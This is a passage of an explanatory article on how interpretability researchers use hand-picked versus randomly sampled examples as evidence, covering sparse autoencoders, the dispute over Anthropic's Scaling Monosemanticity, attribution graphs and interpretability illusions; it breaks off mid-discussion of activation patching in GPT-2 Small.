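# Random samples and hand-picked examples as evidence in interpretability research

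## Features, circuits and how examples are chosen

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network does well on a large amount of data. The people who build a network know how they trained it and can watch what it does, but they cannot simply read off how it works. Interpretability researchers examine the network's parts, say what they do, and offer evidence. Often the evidence is a few examples that the researchers picked because they look good, without saying how many others they looked at. What such examples can prove depends on the claim and on the stage of the research at which they were picked.

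### Neurons, features and circuits

A neuron is a unit of a network. It takes in numbers from earlier units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on one number, its activation. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its neurons has an activation on every token.

Some neurons stand for nearly one thing, which makes them easier to interpret. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, studied InceptionV1, a network that recognises objects in photographs, and found neurons that are active on curved edges at one angle. They gave seven arguments for that reading. For the last, they wrote the weights of a curve detector by hand and got much the same behaviour. But the same network has a neuron that is active on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Researchers call neurons that respond to several different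 things polysemantic, and they are common in language models too.

Researchers therefore study features, which are properties of the input that they suppose the network represents, such as a curve at some angle, text in Arabic, or a mistake in a piece of code. A feature may correspond to one neuron or to a direction, meaning a combination of many neurons in fixed proportions. A network can represent more features than it has neurons if only a few are present at a time, because their directions can then overlap slightly without much interference.

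A circuit is a set of connected parts that carry out one task together. In InceptionV1, Olah and colleagues found a car detector that draws on wheel detectors at the bottom of its patch of the image and window detectors at the top. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model from Anthropic, an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model completed it with "Austin". The researchers traced how parts active for Dallas excite parts active for Texas, which combine with parts for the idea of a capital to make "Austin" more likely. When they suppressed the Texas parts and activated parts for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

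### The sparse autoencoder

The parts in the Dallas circuit were not neurons. They came from a close relative of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. Write the activations at some point in the model as a list of numbers, x. The SAE rewrites x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ Σ z_j d_j

Here d_j is the j-th direction in the dictionary, a list of numbers as long as x that stays the same for every input. The number z_j is the strength of that direction on the present input. The sum runs over the whole dictionary, but nearly all the z_j are zero. (Most versions also add a constant offset.)

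As a toy example with invented numbers, suppose there are two neurons and three directions, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.7, 0.7), and that x = (2.0, 1.1). The SAE might set z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and z₃ = 1.5. Its reconstruction is then (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0.7, 0.7) = (2.05, 1.05), which is close to x but not equal to it. Standard training jointly minimizes both the squared distance between x and its reconstruction and a penalty that grows with the total of the z_j. The penalty drives most of the z_j to zero. Neither term measures whether a person can understand the directions. Researchers hope the directions will be understandable because they expect the model's real features to be sparse as well.

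Dictionaries are large. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries with 73,728 or 131,072 entries, in both cases 32 for every number in x. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries with up to about 34 million entries for Claude 3 Sonnet, another Anthropic model. On average, fewer than 300 entries were active on a token.

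Each entry is called a latent. Many papers call it a feature, but "feature" already has several other meanings, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) explain in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Using a separate word also avoids implying that every latent the SAE produces matches a feature of the model.

A latent is initially identified only by a number. To name it, a researcher runs a large body of text through the model, collects the top-activating examples (the inputs on which the latent is most active) and looks for what they have in common. For one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, these were all passages about the Golden Gate Bridge, so Templeton and colleagues named it after the bridge. A language model can instead read the examples and write an explanation of what they have in common. To score the explanation, a model uses it to predict where the latent will be active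 on new text. The accuracy of those predictions is the automated interpretability score.

### Existence claims and general claims

An existence claim is that something happens at least once, such as that a model has a latent for Arabic script. One sound example proves it, however the researcher found it. A general claim is that something is common or typical, such as that most latents in the dictionary have a clear meaning. Supporting it requires a representative sample, either random or chosen systematically to cover every part of the range. Neel Nanda's *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) contains the same rule.

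In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a very small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) separated hand-picked examples from evidence about typical latents. They first gave what they call an existence proof, using a few latents that they describe as "cherry-picked to be easier to analyze". In a later section, they used other evidence to examine the typical latent. Templeton and colleagues did the same. They presented four latents only to show that interpretable ones exist, then compared the automated scores of 100 random latents with those of 100 random neurons. The latents scored significantly better on average.

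The word "sound" is an important part of the definition. For their Arabic latent, Bricken and colleagues checked that Arabic script is usually present when the latent is active, that removing the latent makes the model worse at predicting Arabic text, that no single neuron plays the same role, and that a second model with a different random start has a very similar latent. One latent needed all these checks because "this latent tracks Arabic script" is itself a general claim about everything that activates it. An author who wants to prove existence may therefore choose the latent freely, but not the inputs that serve as evidence for it.

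### Where selection enters

Before publishing a claim about a trained network, researchers choose which neurons or latents to show, which inputs to show for each, which dataset the inputs come from, which tasks to study and which metric to report. Making one of these choices at random does not remove selection from the others.

Suppose a researcher browses a dictionary of 16,384 latents and publishes ten that have a clear meaning. Readers learn nothing about the share of clear latents except that it is at least 10 in 16,384, or 0.06%. The true share could be that low or close to 100%.

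Suppose the researcher draws 50 latents at random and finds 40 of them clear. The best estimate for the whole dictionary is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 67% to 89%. (A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true share in about 95 of 100 such draws.) That makes somewhere between 11,000 and 14,500 clear latents, a far stronger result than ten, from only 50 inspections. The dictionary's size hardly affects these percentages, which would be the same for 34 million latents. A larger draw narrows the interval. If 400 of 500 latents were clear, it would run from about 76% to 83%.

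The interval covers only the latents that could have been drawn, however, and many latents in real dictionaries are never active. In the largest dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning that they were not active once in 10 million tokens. A random sample from the full list would consist mostly of dead latents, while a sample from the rest would support conclusions only about live ones. Filtering after the draw also narrows the set of latents that the results describe. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) sampled 10,000 latents from a dictionary of about a million. They then dropped the latents for which 2 million tokens of text yielded fewer than 15 examples, and those that often stopped activating when the researchers shortened the examples. Any percentage they report therefore applies only to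 the 2,061 latents that remained, about a fifth of the sample. They had a good reason to filter, since a latent that fails on its own shortened examples cannot be tested fairly on new ones, but they warn that the filter may favour simpler latents.

How often a latent is active can matter as much. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studies a network that predicts protein structure. The researchers first compared two groups of latents matched on activation frequency and found no difference. The matching had put both groups in a high-frequency band where almost no latent has a clear meaning. A broader sample did show a correlation, partly because of how the comparison was set up. In the end, the researchers drew 50 latents from each of three lower-frequency bands.

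Even when the latents are a proper random sample, someone has to judge whether each one is "clear" by looking at inputs. If a latent is active on 100,000 tokens, its top 20 examples are 0.02% of them. An explanation that fits only the tenth of tokens with the strongest activations will fit all 20. Checking random examples from the 100,000 would reveal the problem almost immediately. Even if the explanation failed on only one token in ten, 20 random examples would have an 88% chance of including a failure.

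The Arabic latent shows a similar pattern. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text and 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. But that share falls as activation weakens, from 98% where the latent is strongly active to 25% where it is barely active. A reader who saw only the top examples would miss the weaker activations. Templeton and colleagues found the same decline in their four latents. They print passages from the top 20 for each latent and link to a larger random set. *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders*, an online research post, includes a check called "Uniform Examples", which its authors added because they worried they were deluding themselves by looking only at the top examples.

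One reasonable defence of using the top examples is that strong activations change the model's output the most. Bricken and colleagues make a strong case for this in their one-layer model but admit that they have no conclusive argument for larger models. Even where the defence holds, the top examples are the most important part of a latent's activity rather than a representative sample of it. Any set of activating examples, random or not, also leaves out the inputs on which the latent should be active but isn't. In a random set of texts, for example, the Arabic latent was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", and a different latent was active in exactly those places.

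Even random inputs are random only within the dataset they are drawn from. Sharkey and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which people interpreted the same direction quite differently depending on which dataset the examples came from. The dataset used to train the SAE also matters. According to the same review, SAEs trained on general text mostly lack a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chat-style text have one. A random sample of latents can therefore miss concepts that the model represents, because it can include only latents that the dictionary learned. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary.

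In circuits research, most of the selection happens when researchers choose the task. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they call the cases they present existence proofs and "a biased sample". In one of these cases, the model was writing a rhyming couplet and had candidate rhyme words active before it began the second line. They found such planned words in about half of the poems they examined. For the other half, they leave open whether the model does not always plan or their dictionary missed the relevant latents. A reader who saw only the successful cases could not have guessed either fraction. Sharkey and colleagues note that it is still fairly uncommon for researchers to test whether interpretability tools are useful on tasks that nobody has cherry-picked.

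Two metrics can correctly give the same SAE very different scores. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 and measured how much worse the model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its real activations. One common measure compares this drop in performance with the drop from setting the activations to zero. The SAE scored 98.2% on that measure, but zeroing the activations harms the model so much that even a poor reconstruction scores well. Gao and colleagues preferred to measure how much training compute would produce a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the reconstruction. For this SAE, it was 10% of the compute used to train GPT-4.

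Automated interpretability scores also miss some problems. Gao and colleagues mention a case, from earlier work on such scores, of a unit that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" is much too broad but scores well, because that score depends mostly on whether the explanation covers the places where the unit is active, and only slightly on whether it also covers others. Tian and colleagues had a language model write new texts similar to each latent's own examples, then counted how often the latent was active on them. Most of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9 were active on more than half of the new texts, but 82 (about 6%) were active on half or fewer, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer. Scores are also hard to judge without a random baseline, which applies the same method where there is nothing learned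 to find. Korznikov and colleagues built several such baselines.

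## Arguments for random samples and for striking examples

Critics objected to hand-picked examples in research on image networks before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argued that the field relied too heavily on intuitions from individual examples. They thought researchers too rarely checked whether a method shows something meaningful about the network and whether a single example is typical of what it illustrates. Pictures make this worse because a vivid one creates a strong feeling of understanding, whether or not the picture is accurate. People looking through pictures can also cherry-pick without meaning to.

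### From single examples to best cases

To make a feature visualization, a popular kind of picture, a program starts with an arbitrary image and adjusts it until a chosen neuron is as active as possible. Leavitt and Morcos repeat another researcher's example of how this can go wrong. Suppose a neuron responds to random static, like the picture on an untuned television. The program may produce a plain grey square, which is the average of all such static and looks nothing like the images that activate the neuron most.

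A single neuron can also reveal little about how its network works. One language model has a neuron that tracks whether a text's tone is positive or negative, but when researchers removed it, the model detected tone about as well as before. Leavitt and Morcos therefore ask authors to show where an example lies in the distribution of whatever it illustrates, and to be most sceptical of the pictures that feel most intuitive.

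They are also more critical of existence proofs than most later advocates of sampling. They call the prediction "if selectivity for features matters, we should find selective neurons" weak, because some selective neurons might turn up by chance and others might not do anything important. A strong prediction would be that removing neurons selective for curves lowers accuracy on round objects, and that removing the more selective ones lowers it more.

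Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, reviewed more than 300 works and called cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive". They accept hand-picked examples as illustrations but object to judging a method by them. Doing so leads people to overrate the method and, over time, steers the field towards methods that can explain only simple things. For instance, a method that looks for one neuron per feature can do very well on features that have their own neuron, but it can never describe a feature that many neurons share.

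Their remedy is to test a method on tasks drawn at random, or on tasks that an adversary chooses to make it fail. A study of circuits should try to explain randomly drawn neurons inside its circuits, or find circuits for randomly drawn subtasks. If the method works only in limited cases, the researchers should say so explicitly.

Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the survey, took the argument further in a series of online essays in 2023. Part of his argument is that a network has many neurons and far more ways to combine them into candidate circuits, so some meaningless combinations can look like coherent circuits by accident. If a researcher examines N meaningless candidates and each has a probability p of looking convincing, the expected number of false finds is N × p. To use invented numbers, 10,000 candidates with a 1 in 1,000 chance each would produce ten false finds on average. Casper complained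 that Olah and colleagues had picked out circuits in *Zoom In* without correcting for this. Readers cannot make the correction unless a paper reports how many candidates were examined.

Casper also argued that if hand-picking is normal, researchers will improve the best cases, and the average case may not improve at all. People who rely on a tool need it to work in the average or worst case. Casper compared the cover images of a 2017 article on feature visualization by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert with random images from OpenAI Microscope, a public collection of such pictures. The cover images are easy to describe, and the random ones are much murkier. Nobody scored the images, so the comparison doesn't measure the difference, and readers have to trust Casper's experience that the murky ones are typical. Casper also admitted putting the most favorable example first in his own papers.

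Better evidence comes from a benchmark that Casper and coauthors built. They used networks with 12 trojans, hidden triggers that make a network misbehave, and asked people to identify each trigger in a multiple-choice test using synthesized images. Three of the four feature visualization methods did poorly, and none of the nine methods tested reached a 50% success rate on average. The researchers knew the right answers in advance, so nobody could choose the neurons that happened to look good. However, a method could fail to reveal hidden triggers and still describe ordinary neurons well.

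To avoid hand-picking in the critique itself, Casper examined every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference, with "interpretability" in the title. There were four, and in Casper's judgement none of them tested its method in a way that an engineer would find compelling. The selection rule was open and kept Casper from choosing favourites, but Casper was the only judge and four papers is a very small sample. Even if they had been a random sample of the field, four failures out of four would be compatible with a true failure rate as low as 40%.

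### The dispute over *Scaling Monosemanticity*

In May 2024 Casper applied these standards to Anthropic's largest SAE study. Sixteen days before Templeton and colleagues published it, Casper had listed ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do and given each a probability. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper counted three as done. The other seven included finding and removing a harmful behaviour at least about as well as existing methods can.

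Casper gave each item a probability p, then scored the paper by adding 1 − p for each item done and subtracting p for each item not done. The total equals the number of items done minus the sum of the probabilities. It came to −0.74, so Casper had expected 3.74 items and got 3. This difference is weak evidence for the verdict that the paper "underperformed", especially as the paper did every item Casper had thought more likely than not.

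Casper's complaint does not depend on the score. Casper praised the experiments but called the paper a series of "streetlight demos, and cherry-picked proofs of concept". A streetlight demo uses a problem chosen because the method can solve it, like searching for lost keys only where there is light. Casper also objected to broad statements such as "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models", and wondered whether the research served Anthropic's reputation more than safety.

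Some readers thought this too harsh. One replied that it was important to learn whether the method works on large models, since people could have argued beforehand that it would work better or worse there. Outsiders could run many of the missing tests, but not the scaling experiment. The same reader thought that eye-catching results help build interest in the field. Another asked why steering, which means setting a latent artificially high or low and watching how the output changes, did not count as a practical task. Casper answered that a fair test would first fix a list of desired changes, then try to make them with the SAE and compare the results with those of other ways of changing a model.

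Templeton and colleagues were fairly open about selection, and not only for their four main latents. They said that they had found latents of particular interest mainly with targeted prompts, and that their work does not show that any latent is useful for safety. They also traced how the model gets from the basketball player Kobe Bryant to the capital of California. They called this example "somewhat cherry-picked" and reported that the same analysis had found no interesting intermediate steps for some other prompts.

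Templeton and colleagues also included a small comparison of steering methods in an appendix. They took seven cases in which steering with a latent had already worked, and for each one built an alternative steering direction from a few example texts. The alternative worked about as well in two cases and was not useful in five. Because they chose only cases where the latent had worked, the comparison could not reveal any where the alternative worked and the latent failed. They left a rigorous comparison to future work and noted that, given more examples, other methods might do as well or better.

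Casper's charge of cherry-picking is stronger against the paper's headlines than against its body, where the authors mostly label hand-picked examples as such. The random sample of 100 latents supports the claim that latents are more interpretable than neurons on average. "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features" sounds like a much stronger claim, that most of the dictionary is interpretable.

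An online post from the same period, *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects more specifically that most activations of the Golden Gate Bridge latent have nothing to do with the bridge. It bases this on ratings from a language model, which Templeton and colleagues had asked to judge how well the text at each activation fits the latent's name. By those ratings, the name fits only very strong activations, which the post estimates by eye from a graph to be under 10% of the total. This matters little to someone who wants to steer the model, because they can set the latent to ten times its maximum, where its meaning is clear. But someone who wants an alarm that goes off whenever a "code error" latent is active would get many false alarms.

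The post also reports that 7 of the 22 safety-related latents in the smallest dictionary reappear in some form in the largest, and presents this as evidence that SAEs do not find a consistent set of features. That conclusion is too strong, because all seven matches are on the paper's published list of hand-picked latents, and the other 15 may well have counterparts that the authors did not list. The list therefore cannot show whether SAEs find a consistent set.

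A year later, Neel Nanda gave a milder version of the norm in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. Nanda calls qualitative evidence, such as case studies, potentially "extremely valuable", and asks authors to state how cherry-picked it is. Ideally they should add randomly selected examples for context, unless the claim is only that something exists. Templeton and colleagues would pass most of this test. Nanda also worries about the N in N × p, and advises readers of exploratory work to doubt any result with a p-value above 0.001, because the number of hypotheses that researchers might have tried is vast. (A p-value is the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect.)

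### The defence of striking examples

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who co-wrote *Scaling Monosemanticity* with others, make the general case for striking examples. They start from the youth of the field. Researchers in mature sciences have measurements that they understand and trust, while interpretability researchers do not yet agree on whether "feature" is the right basic concept. In that situation, Olah and Jermyn argue, people too easily invent a metric, assert that it tracks something interesting, and then measure it with great care. The error bars look rigorous, but the metric may not mean what its inventors think it means.

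Their illustration is Anscombe's quartet, four datasets of 11 points each that a statistician built in 1973. All four have nearly the same means, standard deviations and correlation (about 0.82), but they look very different when plotted. The first is a loose cloud around a sloping line, and the second is a smooth curve. In the third, all but one of the points lie on a straight line. In the fourth, ten points have the same horizontal position, and a single distant point produces the whole correlation.

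Anthropic's team had a similar experience. The standard penalty in SAE training is known to push activations below their proper values. The team tried a penalty based on the tanh function, which levels off and so penalizes a very strong activation only slightly more than a fairly strong one. The summary statistics improved, but the latents became harder to interpret. The researchers discovered this only when they looked at the latents, and they did not know why it had happened.

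Olah and Jermyn also argue that numbers are most useful for deciding between a few known hypotheses. A physicist in the 1800s trying to explain the Sun's energy could have compared the available theories very precisely and still missed nuclear physics. When nobody knows what the right hypotheses are, a single number gives researchers too little information to find them.

These are good reasons to look at the data, but not to hand-pick it. Plotting all 11 points solves Anscombe's problem, but publishing only four hand-picked points would mislead readers at least as badly as the correlation does. Similarly, a researcher can read through 50 random latents without using a metric, and would need to do something like that to conclude that a new penalty had made latents in general less interpretable. Much of the apparent disagreement comes from treating qualitative research and random sampling as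 alternatives, when a researcher can do both.

Another of Olah and Jermyn's arguments does bear directly on selection. They describe a "signal of structure", a pattern too intricate to be noise or an artefact of the instrument, which must therefore reflect something in the object under study. Their main example is Robert Hooke's drawing of cells under a microscope. The cells would still be real even if Hooke had looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them. Olah and Jermyn make the same argument about the weights between curve detectors in InceptionV1, which form a pattern too orderly to be random.

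They are pointing out that p, the chance of such a pattern arising by accident, can be tiny. If p were one in a trillion trillion, a researcher could search a billion candidates (N) and still have almost no chance of being fooled. Casper's worry applies when p is moderate, as when a few neurons seem to fit together into a plausible story. The two positions are consistent, and they nearly agree on curve detectors. Casper wrote in 2023 that the later, more detailed work on curve detectors left little room for plausible doubt.

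But p is hard to judge by eye, and a pattern that isn't noise may still not come from the network. Olah and Jermyn give the example of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's decision. The maps can look highly structured, but much of that structure comes from the image. Leavitt and Morcos describe an experiment in which many saliency methods produced nearly the same maps after researchers had reset all of the network's weights. Olah and Jermyn therefore require researchers to consider every other possible source of a pattern before trusting it, and they warn that it is "exceedingly easy to fool oneself" with qualitative research. The warning applies equally to language models, because twenty passages of text have plenty of structure regardless of the network.

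Even a genuine signal proves only that some structure exists. Olah and Jermyn concede that people could still argue about what the pattern between the curve detectors means. The signal also doesn't show how common such structure is. Hooke's drawing established that cork has cells, but biologists needed most of two centuries and observations of many other tissues to establish that plants and animals in general are made of them.

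### How the attribution-graph papers report failures

Anthropic's team did more measuring after the dispute. Its August 2024 *Circuits Updates* included a note on ways to evaluate how interpretable a dictionary's latents are. In March 2025, the team published its work on attribution graphs, the diagrams behind the Dallas example, in one paper that describes and tests the method and another that presents the case studies.

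In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a replacement model, in which latents stand in for most of the original model's neurons, and trace how the latents affect one another on a given prompt. For a small 18-layer model, the best replacement gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a random sample of prompts. The researchers report that they included only prompts that the original model completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, to remove "boring" tokens, so the 50% figure applies to moderately difficult predictions, not text in general.

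They also display 50 randomly sampled latents from each model and link to both high-scoring graphs and graphs that scored especially low. They use their metrics to track improvements and flag prompts on which the method does badly, but not as goals in themselves. Olah and Jermyn recommend a similar use of metrics, and Nanda asks for random displays like these.

Lindsey and colleagues, who present the case studies, warn that their success rate of about a quarter is hard to quantify. It also covers only prompts they chose to try, and they judged for themselves whether an insight was satisfying. The rate on random prompts is unknown, and it could be lower if the team tended to try prompts with an obvious intermediate step, such as the name of a state.

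To guard against fooling themselves, the researchers labelled the latents and sorted them into groups before measuring the effects of suppressing or activating them. They also tried to choose each case before running these validation experiments, so that the results would not influence the choice. These steps make each example more trustworthy, but they don't make the set of examples more representative. The case studies include the plain statement of limited success that Räuker and colleagues asked for, but not the test on randomly drawn tasks that they also requested.

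### Where the two sides part

Nobody in this debate defends using examples chosen for their looks to infer how common something is. One disagreement is over how much a sound existence proof is worth. Nanda thinks it can be a complete result, and Olah and Jermyn think a striking observation can be the start of a science. Leavitt and Morcos think that proving something exists usually explains little about how the network works. The Dallas case is less open to their objection than most, because the researchers changed the intermediate step and the answer changed with it.

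Researchers also disagree about how to judge a method. Lindsey and colleagues write that qualitative investigations are "ultimately the best judge of a method's value", just as people judge a microscope by the discoveries it makes possible. Casper wants methods to be compared on the same terms, using tasks that are fixed in advance and matter to engineers. The microscope comparison is fair for a tool of discovery, but it is less helpful for choosing between two tools, since both can lead to impressive discoveries.

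The sides also disagree about timing. Casper wants exploratory work to continue but thinks it takes up too much of the field's effort. Olah and Jermyn expect good metrics to grow out of qualitative work, and fear that researchers who adopt metrics too early will optimize the wrong thing, as happened with the tanh penalty. Ameisen and colleagues later trained their 2025 replacement models with a tanh penalty, in a different kind of network. Looking at the latents had revealed a real problem with the penalty in one setting, but had not shown that such penalties are bad in general.

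The choice matters most for safety claims, because these are often claims that a model lacks some dangerous mechanism, which no collection of successful examples can establish. Lindsey and colleagues accept this. They hope their method will sometimes catch a problem, but they write that finding none would be only very modest evidence that a model is safe, since there is a significant chance that they would have missed one.

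## Convincing explanations put to further tests

An explanation can fit every example in a paper and still misdescribe what the network does. Researchers call this an interpretability illusion. Hand-picking examples can produce such illusions, but researchers have also found them in randomly drawn neurons, latents with high interpretability scores and interventions that worked as predicted.

### One neuron with three meanings

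BERT, a language model from Google, summarises a sentence as 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its final layer. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 164,246 questions from the website Quora through the model and looked at the ones that most activated neuron 221. These were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears, so the neuron seemed to detect song titles. When the researchers repeated the search on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the top examples began with a date and described an event, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber on 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, the top examples described characters pulling things out of a pocket or briefcase.

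To see how common this is, the researchers used four datasets totaling 624,712 sentences. They drew random neurons and random directions (arbitrary combinations of all 768 neurons). For each, they showed annotators the top ten sentences from one dataset, and they mixed in sets of ten random sentences. The annotators knew which dataset a set came from, but not whether its sentences had been picked at random. Two annotators judged each set.

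| Ten sentences shown | Number | Both saw a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a random neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% |

The patterns were real properties of the sentences, but they changed with the dataset. Across the four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons, so a clear pattern in the top ten is no evidence that a neuron is a special unit. The sample is small. The paper reports 25 neurons, but the counts for the separate datasets add up to 25, so that figure may be the number of sentence sets, from even fewer neurons.

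Bolukbasi and colleagues blame the datasets, the geometry of BERT's activations and the annotators. Each dataset covers a narrow slice of English, and a simple classifier can identify which dataset a sentence came from using the 768 numbers in its BERT activation. The Quora questions farthest along a direction are therefore in a different region of activation space from the Wikipedia sentences farthest along it.

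That explains why the patterns differ, but not why they appear at all. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic, whatever the direction means. The researchers tested this by scoring how closely the distances among the top ten resemble the distances between near neighbours. The score averaged 0.026 where annotators had seen a pattern and 0.010 where they had not. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are very low on a scale that runs to 1, so neighbours may be only part of the explanation. A few odd sentences also recur across neurons. For example, one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is among the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. However, the illusion persisted when the researchers left out the most unusual sentences.

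Annotators also see patterns that may not be there. One reported 0.56 patterns per set and another 1.6.

The researchers drew the neurons at random, so hand-picked neurons cannot explain the result. The error came from reading only the top examples, and only from one dataset. When the researchers used the whole range of activations, they did find directions with a stable meaning. They sorted sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, then checked whether a given word became steadily more common or steadily less common from group to group. This happened in all four datasets for 1.9% of neuron–word pairs. By chance, it would happen for about 1.7% of pairs in a single dataset and almost never in all four.

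Explanations that simplify a whole mechanism can fail in a similar way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to close brackets correctly. Vectors in the second layer determine which earlier brackets it draws on, and the researchers simplified the models by compressing these vectors to as few as four dimensions. On bracket patterns from the training data, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new patterns, the original still performed almost perfectly, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

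### Latents that miss similar texts

The song-title explanation fails because the neuron is active on many other things. An explanation can also fail because a latent is inactive on text that fits the explanation. If a latent seems to represent harmful requests but is active on only half of them, a monitor that relies on it will miss the rest.

Tian and colleagues call the share of suitable texts that activate a latent its sensitivity. Some latents with high interpretability scores failed to activate on at least half of the new texts written to resemble their examples. Low measured sensitivity could also mean that the new texts were poor, so it matters how they were produced. The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, 15 examples that activated the latent and asked for ten similar texts. They left out any description of the latent. In early trials, including one had made the new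 texts less likely to activate the latent, apparently because descriptions are often too general.

Human raters who did not know where each text came from also checked the texts. They judged 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent to be "indistinguishable" from that latent's own examples, compared with 83% of real activating examples. Most of the failures were therefore due to the latents rather than to flaws in the test.

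SAEs with more latents had lower average sensitivity. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, the average was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 latents and 0.85 to 0.87 with about a million. Smaller SAEs of seven different designs showed the same trend. One known cause is absorption, in which, for example, a latent for mathematics doesn't activate on algebra because a more specific latent activates instead.

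In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used paraphrases to measure a latent's sensitivity, or how often it stays active when the wording changes. They studied a type of SAE that keeps only the k highest-scoring latents on each input. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, they increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 latents and k from 32 to 128, since people usually increase the two together. The sensitivity of rare latents fell from 0.650 to 0.585, while the sensitivity of common latents fell only from 0.998 to 0.956.

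When k and the dictionary size were varied separately, raising k from 32 to 128 lowered the average for rare latents from 0.645 to 0.497, while changing the dictionary size moved it by less than two percentage points. Many rare latents only just make the top k, so a slight change of wording pushes them out. Latents closest to the cutoff dropped out 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those farthest above it.

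This conflicts with the earlier study, in which sensitivity fell with dictionary size and rose slightly when more latents were active at once. The two studies measured somewhat different things. Huang and colleagues averaged the activations over a whole text before testing it, and their "rare" latents are active on 0.5% to 5% of inputs. In the million-latent dictionary that Tian and colleagues examined most closely, about 107 latents are active on each token, so the average latent is active on about 0.01% of tokens. Huang and colleagues also found that in Gemma 2 9B, a larger Google model, quadrupling the dictionary size with the same k lowered the sensitivity of rare latents from 0.672 to 0.647, which suggests that dictionary size matters. It is not yet clear how much each factor matters.

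The proposed fix is an extra training penalty that keeps active latents above the cutoff when the wording changes. It raised sensitivity from 0.467 to 0.555 on held-out texts in GPT-2 but did not help in Gemma. Not every loss of activation is a fault, because a latent that tracks a particular word should stop activating when a paraphrase removes that word.

### A successful intervention that misleads

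Researchers often treat interventions as stronger evidence than examples. In activation patching, they run a model on one input, replace part of its activations with those from another input, and see whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a successful intervention can mislead as a hand-picked example can, because the output can change as predicted even when the network does not normally use the patched part. Nanda, who urges authors to show random examples, was the project's main supervisor.

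Their toy network takes a number x and copies it to the output. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and it computes the output by multiplying these by the weights (0, 2, 1) and adding:

0 × x + 2 × 0 + 1 × x = x

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but is disconnected, because its output weight is zero. The second could affect the output but is dormant, staying at zero whatever the input is.

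Now patch along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes the disconnected unit with the dormant one and leaves out the third. Take x = 1 as the original input and x′ = 5 as the source of the patch:

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for the original input and (5, 0, 5) for the source.
2. Their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2, which differ by 4/√2.
3. The patch adds this difference times v, or (2, 2, 0), to the original hidden values, which makes them (3, 2, 1).
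4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patched hidden values are ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x), so the output is (x′ − x) + x = x′, as if the patch had replaced the signal. But the third unit still holds the old value, x. The difference between the two inputs in the disconnected unit activated the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small. They gave the model unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands some milk to somebody. The correct continuation is "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. Earlier work had found that some of the model's components signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later components use this signal to choose the other name. An MLP layer with 3,072 neurons sits between these two groups of components and seemed to contribute almost nothing. The layer passes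 on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions are disconnected from its output.

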